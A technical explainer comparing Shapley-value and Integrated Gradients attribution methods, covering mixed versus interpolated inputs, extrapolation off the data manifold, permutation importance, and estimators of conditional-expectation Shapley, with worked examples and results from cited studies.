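Every size from 0 to $d-1$ therefore has the same total weight. Equivalently, feature $i$ is equally likely to appear at any position in a random order.

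When a feature arrives, the method compares the input just before the feature changes with the input just after. It compares the baseline with a mixture if the feature arrives first, and a mixture with the explicand if it arrives last. At the other $d-2$ positions, both inputs are mixtures, so comparisons between two mixtures receive a fraction $(d-2)/d$ of the weight in a baseline Shapley value. This is 90 per cent with 20 features and 99.98 per cent for an image of 100 × 100 pixels. The output may change more at some positions than at others, so these comparisons' share of the attribution may differ from their share of the weight.

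The fraction is the same for marginal Shapley, as long as each baseline differs from the explicand in every feature. Features with the same value in both records can be left out of the count. If only five of 20 features differ, the fraction falls from 90 to 60 per cent, so a baseline that shares more values with the explicand leads to fewer mixtures.

Not every mixture breaks a given rule. Suppose a rule involves $t$ features. It is safe as long as all $t$ values come from the same record. If one stops a random order at a random point, the number of these features that have already changed is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $t$. All but two of these $t+1$ possibilities split the rule between the records. On average, then, the share of inputs that split it is

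$$\frac{t-1}{t+1},$$

which is a third for a pair of features and a half for a rule like $x_3=x_1x_2$. The total number of features makes no difference. A split rule can also survive by luck, as the pressure of 150/60 does in the table.

The chance that a coalition splits no linked features drops quickly as the number of rules in the data grows. If 20 features form ten linked pairs, only 252 of the 184,756 coalitions of ten features keep every pair together.

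### How IG and baseline Shapley divide the same change

Interpolated and mixed inputs can lead to different attributions even when all the inputs are realistic. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the function $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$, the baseline (0, 0) and the explicand (5, 1). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 216 at the explicand.

Baseline Shapley needs the outputs for the two mixed inputs, $f(5,0)=125$ and $f(0,1)=1$. It gives

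$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(125-0)+\tfrac12(216-1)=170,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(216-125)=46.$$

IG uses the points $(5\alpha,\alpha)$. Both partial derivatives there equal $3(6\alpha)^2=108\alpha^2$, which averages 36 over the path. Multiplying by the change in each feature gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=5\times36=180,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=1\times36=36.$$

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the IG result slightly more principled. The model uses only the sum of the two features. The first feature supplies five sixths of that sum, and IG attributes five sixths of the output to that feature. They call this property proportionality.

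Expanding the cube shows where the two methods differ. Both are linear, so an input's attribution for a sum of terms is the sum of its attributions for each term. The last two columns of the table give the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Term | Value at (5, 1) | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | 125 and 0 | 125 and 0 |
| $3x_1^2x_2$ | 75 | 50 and 25 | 37.5 and 37.5 |
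| $3x_1x_2^2$ | 15 | 5 and 10 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The two middle terms are zero at both mixed inputs, so baseline Shapley splits them evenly regardless of the exponents. IG with a zero baseline splits them in proportion to the exponents.

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that the two methods agree if a model is a sum of smooth functions of single features and products of different features, such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_1x_2x_3$. The methods disagree on $x_1x_2^2$. Feng and colleagues also fitted neural networks to simulated data and found no very large differences between the methods. They recommend baseline Shapley because it also works for tree ensembles. However, they drew all the features independently from the same interval, so the training data covered the mixed inputs as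 well as the interpolated ones. Their simulations therefore don't show how much the methods differ when features are strongly related and the mixed inputs fall outside the data.

Sundararajan and Najmi's other example is the minimum function, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with the same baseline and explicand. As before, IG gives the whole change to the smaller feature, here the second. At the mixed inputs (5, 0) and (0, 1) the minimum is 0, so baseline Shapley gives

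$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12.$$

The February 2020 version of their paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 instead. Those values come from dropping an absent feature from the minimum, which makes $v(\{1\})=5$ and $v(\{2\})=1$, but the paper's definition sets an absent feature to its baseline value, here 0. A negative attribution is also impossible here because the minimum never falls when either feature rises, and *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) proves that baseline Shapley then gives no feature a negative value.

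### Are mixed inputs less realistic than interpolated ones?

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that baseline Shapley's mixed inputs are less realistic than IG's, and they base this on photographs with a black baseline. IG dims the whole photograph, which keeps its shapes and the relative brightness of neighbouring pixels. Baseline Shapley loses both because it blacks out some pixels and leaves the others unchanged. Blacking out half the pixels at random covers the picture with thousands of specks that no ordinary photograph has.

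Researchers had little direct experience with these mixed images because baseline Shapley takes so much computation on images. Even a 28 × 28 pixel image has about $3.2\times10^{1930}$ possible pixel orders. Schut and colleagues know of earlier uses only on very small images or with as few as ten samples.

Schut and colleagues' own method interpolates between baseline Shapley and IG. It puts the pixels in a random order, divides them into groups of $m$ and fades in one group at a time. While a group fades in, earlier groups are already at their explicand values and later groups are still at the baseline. If $m=1$, the result equals baseline Shapley, and if $m$ is the number of pixels, it equals IG. They found that even large groups gave attribution maps very similar to those of baseline Shapley, with a small fraction of the computation. This suggests that baseline Shapley differs from IG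 more because of the mix of explicand and baseline pixels around each group than because it switches pixels one at a time.

Interpolation has a general advantage when features are linearly related. Suppose a loan model takes salary, other income and total income. The explicand's values are 60, 10 and 70 (in thousands), and the baseline's are 30, 20 and 50. The point halfway between them is 45, 15 and 60, where salary and other income still add up to the total, as they do at every other point on the line. They don't add up to the total in any of the six mixtures of explicand and baseline values. For example, one mixture has a salary of 60, other income of 20 and a total of 50.

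If two inputs satisfy a linear inequality, every point on the straight line between them does too. For example, the midpoint between blood pressures of 95/60 and 150/100 is 122.5/80, and systolic pressure stays above diastolic along the whole line.

The advantage is smaller for Kumar and colleagues' product rule, $x_3=x_1x_2$. With the explicand (1, 2, 2) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), every point strictly between the two ends of the line breaks the rule. At the halfway point, (0.5, 1, 1), the third feature is 1 but should be 0.5. Two of the six mixtures, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), obey the rule. In the other four, the third feature is wrong by 2, whereas the error on the line is never more than 0.5.

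When the data form separate groups, interpolation can pass through the gap between them. In the outlier data, a straight line from a typical record near 0 to one near 1 passes through a point where all 20 features equal 0.5. The paper's worked example uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts this point ten standard deviations from both groups in every feature. Shapley mixtures of the same two records contain only ordinary values, but in combinations that hardly ever occur.

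For discrete features, mixed inputs can be more realistic than interpolated ones, which reverses Sundararajan and Najmi's ranking. Mase and colleagues give an example with three independent binary features, where all eight combinations are equally common. Any mixture of two records is therefore an ordinary record, while every interpolated input contains fractions that never occur. They also consider a version in which (1, 1, 0) is impossible. If the explicand is (0, 0, 0) and the baseline is (1, 1, 1), one of the six mixtures is then impossible, but so are all the interpolated inputs. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) cites the ability to handle binary predictors as an advantage of its own variant of IG, which is based on observed data.

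For text, IG uses shortened embeddings that match no words. But if baseline Shapley replaces some words with a mask token and keeps the rest, every vector the model receives is from its vocabulary. Some language models learn by filling in masked words, so a partly masked sentence is a typical training example for them.

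## How do unrealistic inputs change an explanation?

An unrealistic input doesn't always harm an explanation. The impossible inputs in the thermometer example did no damage, because the model was $f=x_1$ everywhere. The harm comes from models that behave in some arbitrary way where there are no data. The argument that this can affect attributions has three steps:

1. Training fits a model to data, so it determines the model's outputs only on the data and close to them.
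2. Attribution methods use the model's outputs away from the data, or gradients in directions in which the data never vary.
3. Two models can therefore make the same prediction on every realistic input and still get different attributions.

### One set of predictions, many explanations

Suppose the two thermometers always agree, as before, but the model has an extra term:

$$f_c(x_1,x_2)=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2).$$

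The bracket is zero on every data point, so the model outputs $x_1$ there for any value of $c$, and no test on real data can distinguish $c=0$ from $c=10$.

The explicand is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). For IG, the partial derivatives are $1+c$ and $-c$ at every point, and each feature moves by 1, so the attributions are $(1+c,\,-c)$. Baseline Shapley needs the outputs for the two mixed inputs, $f_c(1,0)=1+c$ and $f_c(0,1)=-c$, and arrives at the same result:

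$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1+c)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-(-c)\bigr)=1+c,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(-c)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-(1+c)\bigr)=-c.$$

Marginal Shapley takes its baselines from the data, where both readings equal a random number $U$ between 0 and 1. Then $v(\varnothing)=\tfrac12$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$, as before, and the other two coalitions give

$$v(\{1\})=\mathbb{E}[1+c(1-U)]=1+\tfrac c2,\qquad v(\{2\})=\mathbb{E}[U+c(U-1)]=\tfrac12-\tfrac c2.$$

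The attributions are $\bigl(\tfrac12+\tfrac c2,\,-\tfrac c2\bigr)$. Conditional-expectation Shapley runs the model only on inputs with equal readings, where the extra term is zero, so its attributions don't depend on $c$.

| Method | Any $c$ | $c=0$ | $c=-1$ | $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG and baseline Shapley | $(1+c,\,-c)$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (11, −10) |
| Marginal Shapley | $(\tfrac12+\tfrac c2,\,-\tfrac c2)$ | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (5.5, −5) |
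| Conditional-expectation Shapley | $(\tfrac14,\,\tfrac14)$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

With $c=-1$ the model is $x_2$, and the first three methods give all the credit to the other thermometer. With $c=10$, IG attributes a decrease of 10 in the output to the second thermometer, although the output on real data is never above 1.

IG's attributions depend on $c$ even though its path never leaves the data, because each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one reading alone. The data determine the slope along the line, which is the sum of the two partial derivatives, $(1+c)+(-c)=1$, but not how to divide that sum between the features.

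The same is true with more features. If $k$ hidden variables generate $d$ features with almost no noise, the data determine the model's slope in only $k$ directions at each point, leaving the other $d-k$ undetermined. IG can therefore depend on slopes that the data don't determine, even when every input on its path is realistic.

The extra term is also just one of many that would work. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* points out that adding a multiple of the left side of any equation the features satisfy, such as $x_1-x_2=0$, to any of the model's inputs leaves every prediction on the data unchanged. With $d-k$ equations and $d$ inputs, there are $d(d-k)$ ways to do this, or 380 for 20 features that all measure one hidden variable.

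Real thermometers never agree perfectly, so real data carry some information about $c$, but it can be very little. If the readings typically differ by 0.01, changing $c$ from 0 to 1 moves a typical prediction by 0.01, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The same change moves IG's attributions from (1, 0) to (2, −1).

For conditional-expectation Shapley to be completely stable, the readings must also be exactly equal. In most real data, odd combinations are rare but possible, and conditional expectations give them some weight. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* argues that changing a model in these low-density regions can alter conditional-expectation attributions too. Researchers have exploited the sensitivity of off-manifold methods to make biased models look fair.

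### What determines the model away from the data?

A defender of these methods can object to the first step that even if the data don't determine $c$, the training procedure does, and the resulting value may be sensible.

Suppose a developer fits a linear model to the thermometer data by gradient descent. Because the two features are always equal, every training step changes both coefficients by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and those are also the IG attributions. A different random start gives different attributions for the same predictions. A small penalty on large coefficients removes this dependence on the random start and makes both coefficients about 0.5. The objection is therefore partly right, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce $c=10$. But the attributions still depend on the choice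 of penalty or the random start as well as the data.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, tested more flexible models. In one simulation the target was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect of its own. They trained 100 random forests and 100 small neural networks and examined their predictions for inputs with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, or the reverse.

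The forests' errors followed a consistent pattern. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average target value of the training cases in each box. The point (1, 0) has no data near it, so the training cases in its box are far away. If the tree has split on $x_1$, those cases have high values of $x_1$, and the prediction is close to the correct value of 1. If it has split on $x_2$, they have low values of both features, and the prediction is close to 0. A forest averages the two kinds of tree, so its output at (1, 0) depends on $x_2$ although the target does not.

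The networks instead disagreed with one another. The standard deviation of their predictions rose sharply away from the data, as if each network had a different value of $c$. Retraining can therefore reveal some of a network's arbitrary behaviour, but it mostly reproduces the same error in a forest.

A defender can also accept all three steps but deny that they describe a fault. The models with $c=0$ and $c=10$ differ when the second thermometer breaks. If it reads 0 while the first reads 1, the model with $c=0$ outputs 1 and the model with $c=10$ outputs 11. An engineer responsible for the thermometers would want an explanation that distinguishes these models, and of the three methods, only conditional-expectation Shapley fails to do so.

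Hooker and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as given and summarizes its behaviour, from using the model to learn about the process that produced the data. Their criticism applies to the second use, where the model's errors away from the data lead to wrong conclusions about that process.

Even for an audit, however, the attributions can be hard to use. In the thermometer model, a single number, $c$, describes all of the model's behavior away from the data, and anyone can calculate it from the attributions. But a neural network may behave differently at every mixed input. An attribution averages this behavior into one number per feature, and the auditor can't tell from that number which inputs produced it or whether any of them could occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* similarly argues that evaluating a model on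 spliced data is not a controlled study of how the model depends on its features.

### Permutation importance

In their main experiment, Hooker and colleagues study permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. This method shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's error increases. It gives the feature a score over the whole data set, not an attribution for one prediction. But its inputs are the same as marginal Shapley's mixed inputs for coalitions that lack a single feature, so they can be unrealistic for the same reason. In a model that uses sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men.

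The data in the experiment had ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the target was

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\text{noise},$$

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation the researchers varied. For the true formula, permutation importance depends only on a feature's coefficient and its variance, so the first five features should tie at any correlation. Instead, the estimated importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was too high, and the error grew as the correlation rose.

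The boxes in the decision trees explain why a correlated feature can get some of its partner's importance, but not why both features gain importance. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* suggests that $x_1$ and $x_2$ together carry a stronger signal when they vary together, so the trees split on them more often. As a result, someone who repeatedly discards the least important feature may keep both correlated features and discard a better predictor.

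Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the experiment with 2,000 records, a correlation parameter of 0.9 and 50 runs. The importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose in the random forest. In the linear model and the neural network, it stayed close to its value for independent features, which is 0.167 in the true formula. These two models explained about 99 per cent of the variance in new data, and the forest explained 85 per cent. Correlation therefore inflates the scores only when the learning method also extrapolates badly.

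Borgonovo and colleagues treat a much lower figure, 0.033, as the correct importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at this correlation. They get it by replacing a feature only with values that are plausible given the other features. Since $x_2$ nearly determines $x_1$, the replacements are close to the original value and the error barely increases. By this standard, even the linear model's permutation importances for the two features are five times too high, although its predictions are almost perfect. This gap comes from the different definition of importance, not from extrapolation. Criticisms of permutation often conflate the two, but better extrapolation would not remove this gap.

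### A Shapley value of 448 for a house worth 9

Borgonovo and colleagues also computed SHAP values for a regression on the Boston Housing data, a 1978 data set of 506 entries with 13 features and house values in thousands of dollars. The regression included products of pairs of features and predicted well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92 on test data. For one house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, the local tax rate got a SHAP value of 448.

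The mean house value is about 22.5, so efficiency requires this house's attributions to add up to roughly $6-22.5=-16.5$. The other twelve features' attributions must therefore total about −465. As with (11, −10) in the thermometer example, large opposite attributions nearly cancel. At least one of the mixed inputs used to compute the attribution of 448 had a predicted value of about −1,000.

The SHAP values are calculated correctly from outputs that the regression does produce for unusual combinations of features. They would be a useful warning to anyone who planned to apply the regression to such combinations, but they don't help explain why this house got a low prediction.

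The researchers found that extrapolation was a smaller problem for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. Even so, unrestricted permutation gave one of the network's features an importance about 300 per cent higher than their restricted version did. The forest was the least affected of the three models, but the ranking was reversed in the ten-feature simulation, so it is risky to assume that one type of model is always safe.

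### Outliers with a known cause

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* reported an experiment in 2020 that was designed to show marginal Shapley giving a wrong answer. The experiment used 10,000 records of the synthetic outlier data described earlier, in which an outlier's first five readings are inconsistent with its other fifteen. The detector was an isolation forest, which identifies outliers as the records that take few random splits to separate from the rest.

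An explanation counted as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest Shapley values. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level (a standard deviation of 0.01), and two-thirds were wrong at 0.15. Conditional-expectation Shapley values, computed from the known distribution, had a far lower error rate at every noise level. In one marginal explanation, $x_7$ got more credit than $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although its reading was ordinary.

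A calculation shows how $x_7$ can get so much credit. Suppose an outlier's first five readings are near 1 and its other fifteen are near 0. If the baseline is a normal record near 0, only the first five features differ from it, and they share all the credit. If the baseline is a normal record near 1, those five already match it, and the other fifteen share the credit. The two kinds of baseline are equally common, so if the detector treats all features alike, each of the first five gets $\tfrac12\times\tfrac15=\tfrac1{10}$ of the total, and each of the others gets $\tfrac12\times\tfrac1{15}=\tfrac1{30}$.

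The ranking is still correct, but the gap is only a factor of three. An isolation forest chooses its splits at random and does not treat all features alike, which may be enough to reverse the order of some features.

The gap is wider with conditional expectations. A perfect detector's expected output stays near zero until the coalition contains a reading from each group, because only a contradiction between the groups reveals an outlier. The credit goes to the feature that completes the first contradictory pair. In a random order, the first feature comes from the group of fifteen with probability 3/4, and one of the five then completes the pair. Each of the five therefore gets $\tfrac34\times\tfrac15=\tfrac3{20}$, which is nine times the $\tfrac14\times\tfrac1{15}=\tfrac1{60}$ that each of the others gets.

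But the standard of correctness in this experiment is based on how the researchers made the data, not on how the detector works. A detector that flags a record whenever $x_1$ and $x_7$ differ by more than 0.5 would also be almost perfectly accurate at a noise level of 0.05. Marginal Shapley would give about half the credit to $x_1$, half to $x_7$ and none to the rest. That explanation matches how this detector works, but it would be wrong by the experiment's standard. Conditional-expectation Shapley would be right by that standard, even though it would give $x_2$, which the detector ignores, nine times as much credit as $x_7$.

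The paper attributes the errors to uncontrolled behaviour on unrealistic inputs, and cites the mixed inputs that the detector flagged. But a record with some readings near 0 and others near 1 is an outlier in these data, so the detector was right to flag it. The experiment shows that marginal Shapley is unreliable for finding which features make a record unusual, but it is much weaker evidence that marginal Shapley misdescribes the detector.

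### Digits and shellfish

The same paper also used a simple neural network on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. For each image, the marginal and conditional attributions summed to the same total over all pixels. The conditional attributions clearly traced the pen strokes and also marked some important blank areas, while the marginal ones were fainter and spread over the whole region of the digit.

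People expect an explanation of a digit to look like the digit, so the clearer pictures are not necessarily more faithful to the network. The researchers also took a more informative measurement, recording how much adding a pixel changed $v$ at each coalition size. In the marginal calculation, nearly all the change came from very large coalitions, when most of the image was already in place. With conditional expectations, far fewer pixels were enough to change $v$.

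Because every coalition size has the same total weight, most of the weight in these marginal attributions fell on uninformative comparisons between splices for which the network gave nearly the same output. The failure in the housing data was different, because the unrealistic inputs there produced enormous outputs.

In the last experiment, a neural network predicted whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, were older than the median age. It used eight features, including three lengths and four weights that are all closely related, and was right 78 per cent of the time. The researchers averaged the attributions for the correct answer over the data, so that each feature's average could be read as its share of the network's accuracy. One feature had a large negative share in the marginal version, as though the network would do better without it, but the shares were positive in the conditional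 version.

A negative share can arise without any extrapolation, as a simpler example in the paper shows. One can think of its two features as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment, and of the outcome as death. Sicker patients get more treatment, so death is more common among patients who get more treatment, but at any given severity the treatment slightly lowers the risk. The researchers fitted a decision tree that matched these probabilities precisely, and marginal Shapley gave treatment a negative share.

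The tree makes no errors here, even on rare combinations of inputs. Intensive treatment lowers its predicted risk of death, but most intensively treated patients are severe cases who often die, so the feature tends to move the prediction away from what happened. Marginal Shapley describes this effect correctly. Reading the result as the feature's share of the model's accuracy would be a mistake, because knowing a patient's treatment helps predict death when the severity is unknown.

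The negative share for abalone could have the same harmless cause, or it could come from erratic outputs on animals with unrealistic combinations of length and weight. Retraining the network from several random starts would help distinguish the two, because a real effect of the feature should recur each time, while erratic outputs should vary between networks.

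## What does conditional-expectation Shapley average over, and can it be computed?

Conditional-expectation Shapley avoids unrealistic inputs by averaging the model's output over real cases that share the explicand's known values. But most data sets contain too few such cases, so people estimate the average. A bad estimate can bring the unrealistic inputs back.

### Matching rows in a table

Sundararajan and Najmi restate the definition as a procedure that computes $v(S)$ by averaging the model's predictions over the rows of the data that agree with the explicand on every feature in $S$. With the empty coalition, every row qualifies, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction. With the full coalition, only rows identical to the explicand qualify, so the value is $f(x)$.

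Suppose a model predicts the risk of heart disease, in per cent, from two yes/no features. It starts at 10 and adds 15 for smoking and 5 for inactivity. The data contain 20 people:

| Smoker | Inactive | People | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 8 | 30 |
| yes | no | 2 | 25 |
| no | yes | 2 | 15 |
| no | no | 8 | 10 |

The explicand is an inactive smoker. The average prediction for all 20 people is 20. For the ten smokers it is $(8\times30+2\times25)/10=29$, and for the ten inactive people it is $(8\times30+2\times15)/10=27$. The attributions are therefore

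$$\phi_{\text{smoking}}=\tfrac12(29-20)+\tfrac12(30-27)=6,\qquad \phi_{\text{inactivity}}=\tfrac12(27-20)+\tfrac12(30-29)=4.$$

Marginal Shapley gives 7.5 and 2.5. When only inactivity is known, it pairs inactivity with the smoking status of each of the 20 people, half of whom smoke. Row matching uses only the inactive people, 80 per cent of whom smoke, so learning that someone is inactive raises the expected prediction by more than the 5 points in the model's formula.

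A program can process one ordering of the features at a time. It starts with the whole table and, as it adds each feature, deletes the rows that differ from the explicand on that feature. It never needs to restore a deleted row, because a row that does not match on one feature cannot match on any set that includes it.

### Why independence removes the difference

If each line of the table had five people, smoking and inactivity would be independent. The smokers' average prediction would be 27.5 and the inactive people's would be 22.5, which are the values that marginal Shapley uses. The general argument takes two steps:

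$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S;\,X_{N\setminus S})\mid X_S=x_S]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S;\,X_{N\setminus S})].$$

The first equality fills in the known values. The second drops the condition because, under independence, the distribution of the absent features does not depend on the known ones. The right-hand side is marginal Shapley's value function.

This has to hold for every coalition, so the features must be jointly independent, and zero correlation between pairs is not enough. The result applies to the distribution the data come from. In a finite table, row matching and marginal Shapley can give completely different attributions even if the features are independent in the population.

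### When no other row matches

Continuous measurements seldom repeat exactly. Suppose that no other row shares any of the explicand's values. Fixing a single feature then leaves only the explicand, so $v(S)=f(x)$ for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever feature comes first in an order gets the whole difference between $f(x)$ and the average prediction, and the others get nothing. Each of the $d$ features comes first equally often, so

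$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{d}\qquad\text{for every }i.$$

The model has dropped out of the formula except for its prediction and its average.

Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on their data from 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model to predict how far the disease would progress in a year, using only three of the ten features: BMI, blood pressure and one of the six blood serum measurements. Some values in the data repeat, and row matching gave attributions that differed between features. For example, attributions for BMI varied more from patient to patient than those for sex. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. If a patient's prediction were 50 points above average, each feature would get 5 points, including the seven that the model doesn't use.

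One remedy is to accept rows that nearly match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating two patients as equal on a feature if their values differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and then by less than 0.2. They found no principle for choosing the threshold, even though it changed the attributions.

A rough calculation shows that these settings can help only a little. If a feature is normally distributed, about 8 per cent of patients lie within 0.1 standard deviations of an average patient. Out of 442 patients, that leaves 35 after matching on one feature, 3 after matching on two independent features, and usually nobody but the explicand after three. Doubling the window leaves 70, 11 and 2, so it allows matching on about one more feature. There are more matches when features are correlated and fewer when the explicand is an unusual patient. A much wider window would include enough patients,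 but they would not be much like the explicand.

Row matching works when there are few features, each with few values. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* used it in 2020 for a random forest that used ten yes/no features about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. These features have only 1,024 possible combinations, so the data contained enough matches to serve as a reference for testing other estimators.

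### Drawing replacements from an estimated distribution

One family of estimators models how the features depend on one another. It draws plausible values for the absent features from that model, runs the predictor on the completed inputs and averages the outputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed several such methods in 2019.

Their Gaussian method assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution, so the conditional distributions have exact formulas. If two standardized features have correlation $\rho$ and the first equals $x_1$, the second is normal with mean $\rho x_1$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. With $\rho=0.9$ and $x_1=2$, the method draws replacements for the second feature with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.44. The copula method keeps each feature's own distribution, however skewed, and assumes normality only for the dependence between features. It converts each value's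 rank to a normal score, draws new scores with the Gaussian formulas and converts them back to feature values.

The kernel method, also called the empirical method, makes no such assumption. It weights each training row by how close it is to the explicand on the known features, using a distance that accounts for those features' scales and correlations. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, describe it as drawing absent values from training rows that resemble the explicand. The model still receives inputs that mix two records, but the two records are similar. If every row has equal weight, the method becomes marginal Shapley.

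A wrong assumption can have the same effect. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, $x_3=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features. The product has zero correlation with both of them, so a fitted Gaussian distribution and the copula both treat all three features as independent. When $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$ are known, $x_3$ must be 2, but both methods draw it from its overall distribution around 0. The model may then receive (1, 2, −0.5), the same impossible input that marginal Shapley gave it, even though these methods are supposed to compute a conditional expectation.

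More flexible samplers learn the dependence with a neural network. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* uses a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder turns a complete record $x$ into a distribution over a few hidden variables $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into a distribution over records. The paper adds a masked encoder that receives only the features in the coalition, with every absent feature set to −1, a value that never occurs in the data. Training pushes the masked encoder's distribution over $z$ towards the one that the ordinary encoder produces from the whole record. The sampler is then

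$$\hat p(x'\mid x_S)=\int p(x'\mid z)\,r(z\mid x_S)\,dz,$$

where $r$ is the masked encoder and $p(x'\mid z)$ is the decoder. To draw a sample, a program picks a $z$ that is plausible given the known features and decodes it.

For a partly covered digit, $z$ might represent which digit it is and how the handwriting slants. But once $z$ is fixed, the decoder samples each feature separately, so the samples lose any relation between features that $z$ doesn't capture. Chen and colleagues also point out that a sampler has to be accurate for an exponential number of conditional distributions, which is hard to check.

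### Predicting the average directly

Computing Shapley values requires only the average output for each coalition, not the samples themselves. The other family of estimators therefore trains a regression to predict $f(x)$ from the known features alone. This works because the average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Among the ten smokers in the table, eight have a prediction of 30 and two have a prediction of 25. If we know only that someone smokes, the guess that minimizes expected squared error is the average, 29, which is $v(\{\text{smoking}\})$.

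*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* trains one surrogate network, $g$, for all coalitions. Each training step takes a real record and a random coalition, masks the absent features with −1 and adjusts $g$ to reduce $|f(x)-g(x_S)|^2$. The explained model $f$ runs only on complete, real records, while masked inputs go only to $g$, which is trained on them. Training the predictor itself with masks is a different fix. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) also uses a surrogate network to approximate the conditional expectations.

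Each predictor needs its own surrogate, while a sampler can serve every model trained on the same data. But in the 2020 experiments, the surrogate needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder for the same precision. It also avoids unrealistic inputs to $f$ altogether. However, if $g$ has learned some coalitions badly, the errors pass directly into the attributions.

To compare estimators, the paper measures the squared difference between the model's output on a complete record and the estimate $\hat v(S)$ made from part of that record, averaged over records, coalitions and classes:

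| Data | Marginal | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Row matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

The error cannot reach zero, since part of a record does not fix the model's output. It splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-\hat v(S))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v(S)-\hat v(S))^2\bigr].$$

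No estimator can reduce the variance term, which is 4 for the ten smokers. The correct value of 29 therefore has a mean squared error of 4, while marginal Shapley's value of 27.5 has a mean squared error of $4+1.5^2=6.25$.

On the drug data, row matching gives a lowest achievable error of 0.0436. Marginal Shapley exceeds this by 0.0198, the autoencoder by 0.0100 and the surrogate by only 0.0005. For the digits, the minimum is unknown, so some or even all of the surrogate's error of 0.0121 could be unavoidable. But marginal Shapley's error is 0.0327 higher than the surrogate's, so that much of it is avoidable.

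The score measures closeness to the conditional expectation, which marginal Shapley is not designed to estimate, so the marginal column is not evidence that marginal Shapley is a worse explanation. The score is a fair test of the estimators that are designed for this, and among them the surrogate beat the autoencoder on all four data sets.

### A comparison from 2026

Another option is to fit a separate regression for every coalition. In an earlier comparison that Olsen and Christensen build on, this was the most accurate approach in most cases, but 14 features already require 16,382 regressions. To reduce the computation, they tried TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN receives a table with known answers and some new rows, and predicts the answers for the new rows without further training. To estimate $v(S)$, Olsen and Christensen gave it only the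 columns in $S$, with the explained model's outputs as the answers.

They compared it with existing methods on five benchmarks. Their error measure was nearly the same as the 2020 study's, but it weighted every coalition equally. The scales differ between rows because the models predict different quantities. "Independence" means that the method ignores all dependence between known and absent features, as marginal Shapley does. The TabPFN column shows the best of six settings.

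| Data (features) | Independence | Gaussian | Autoencoder | Separate random forests | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous (7) | 8.679 | 1.349 | 1.182 | 1.239 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all (8) | 9.144 | – | 1.180 | 1.259 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.196 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Wine (11) | 0.145 | 0.118 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult income (14) | 0.041 | – | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

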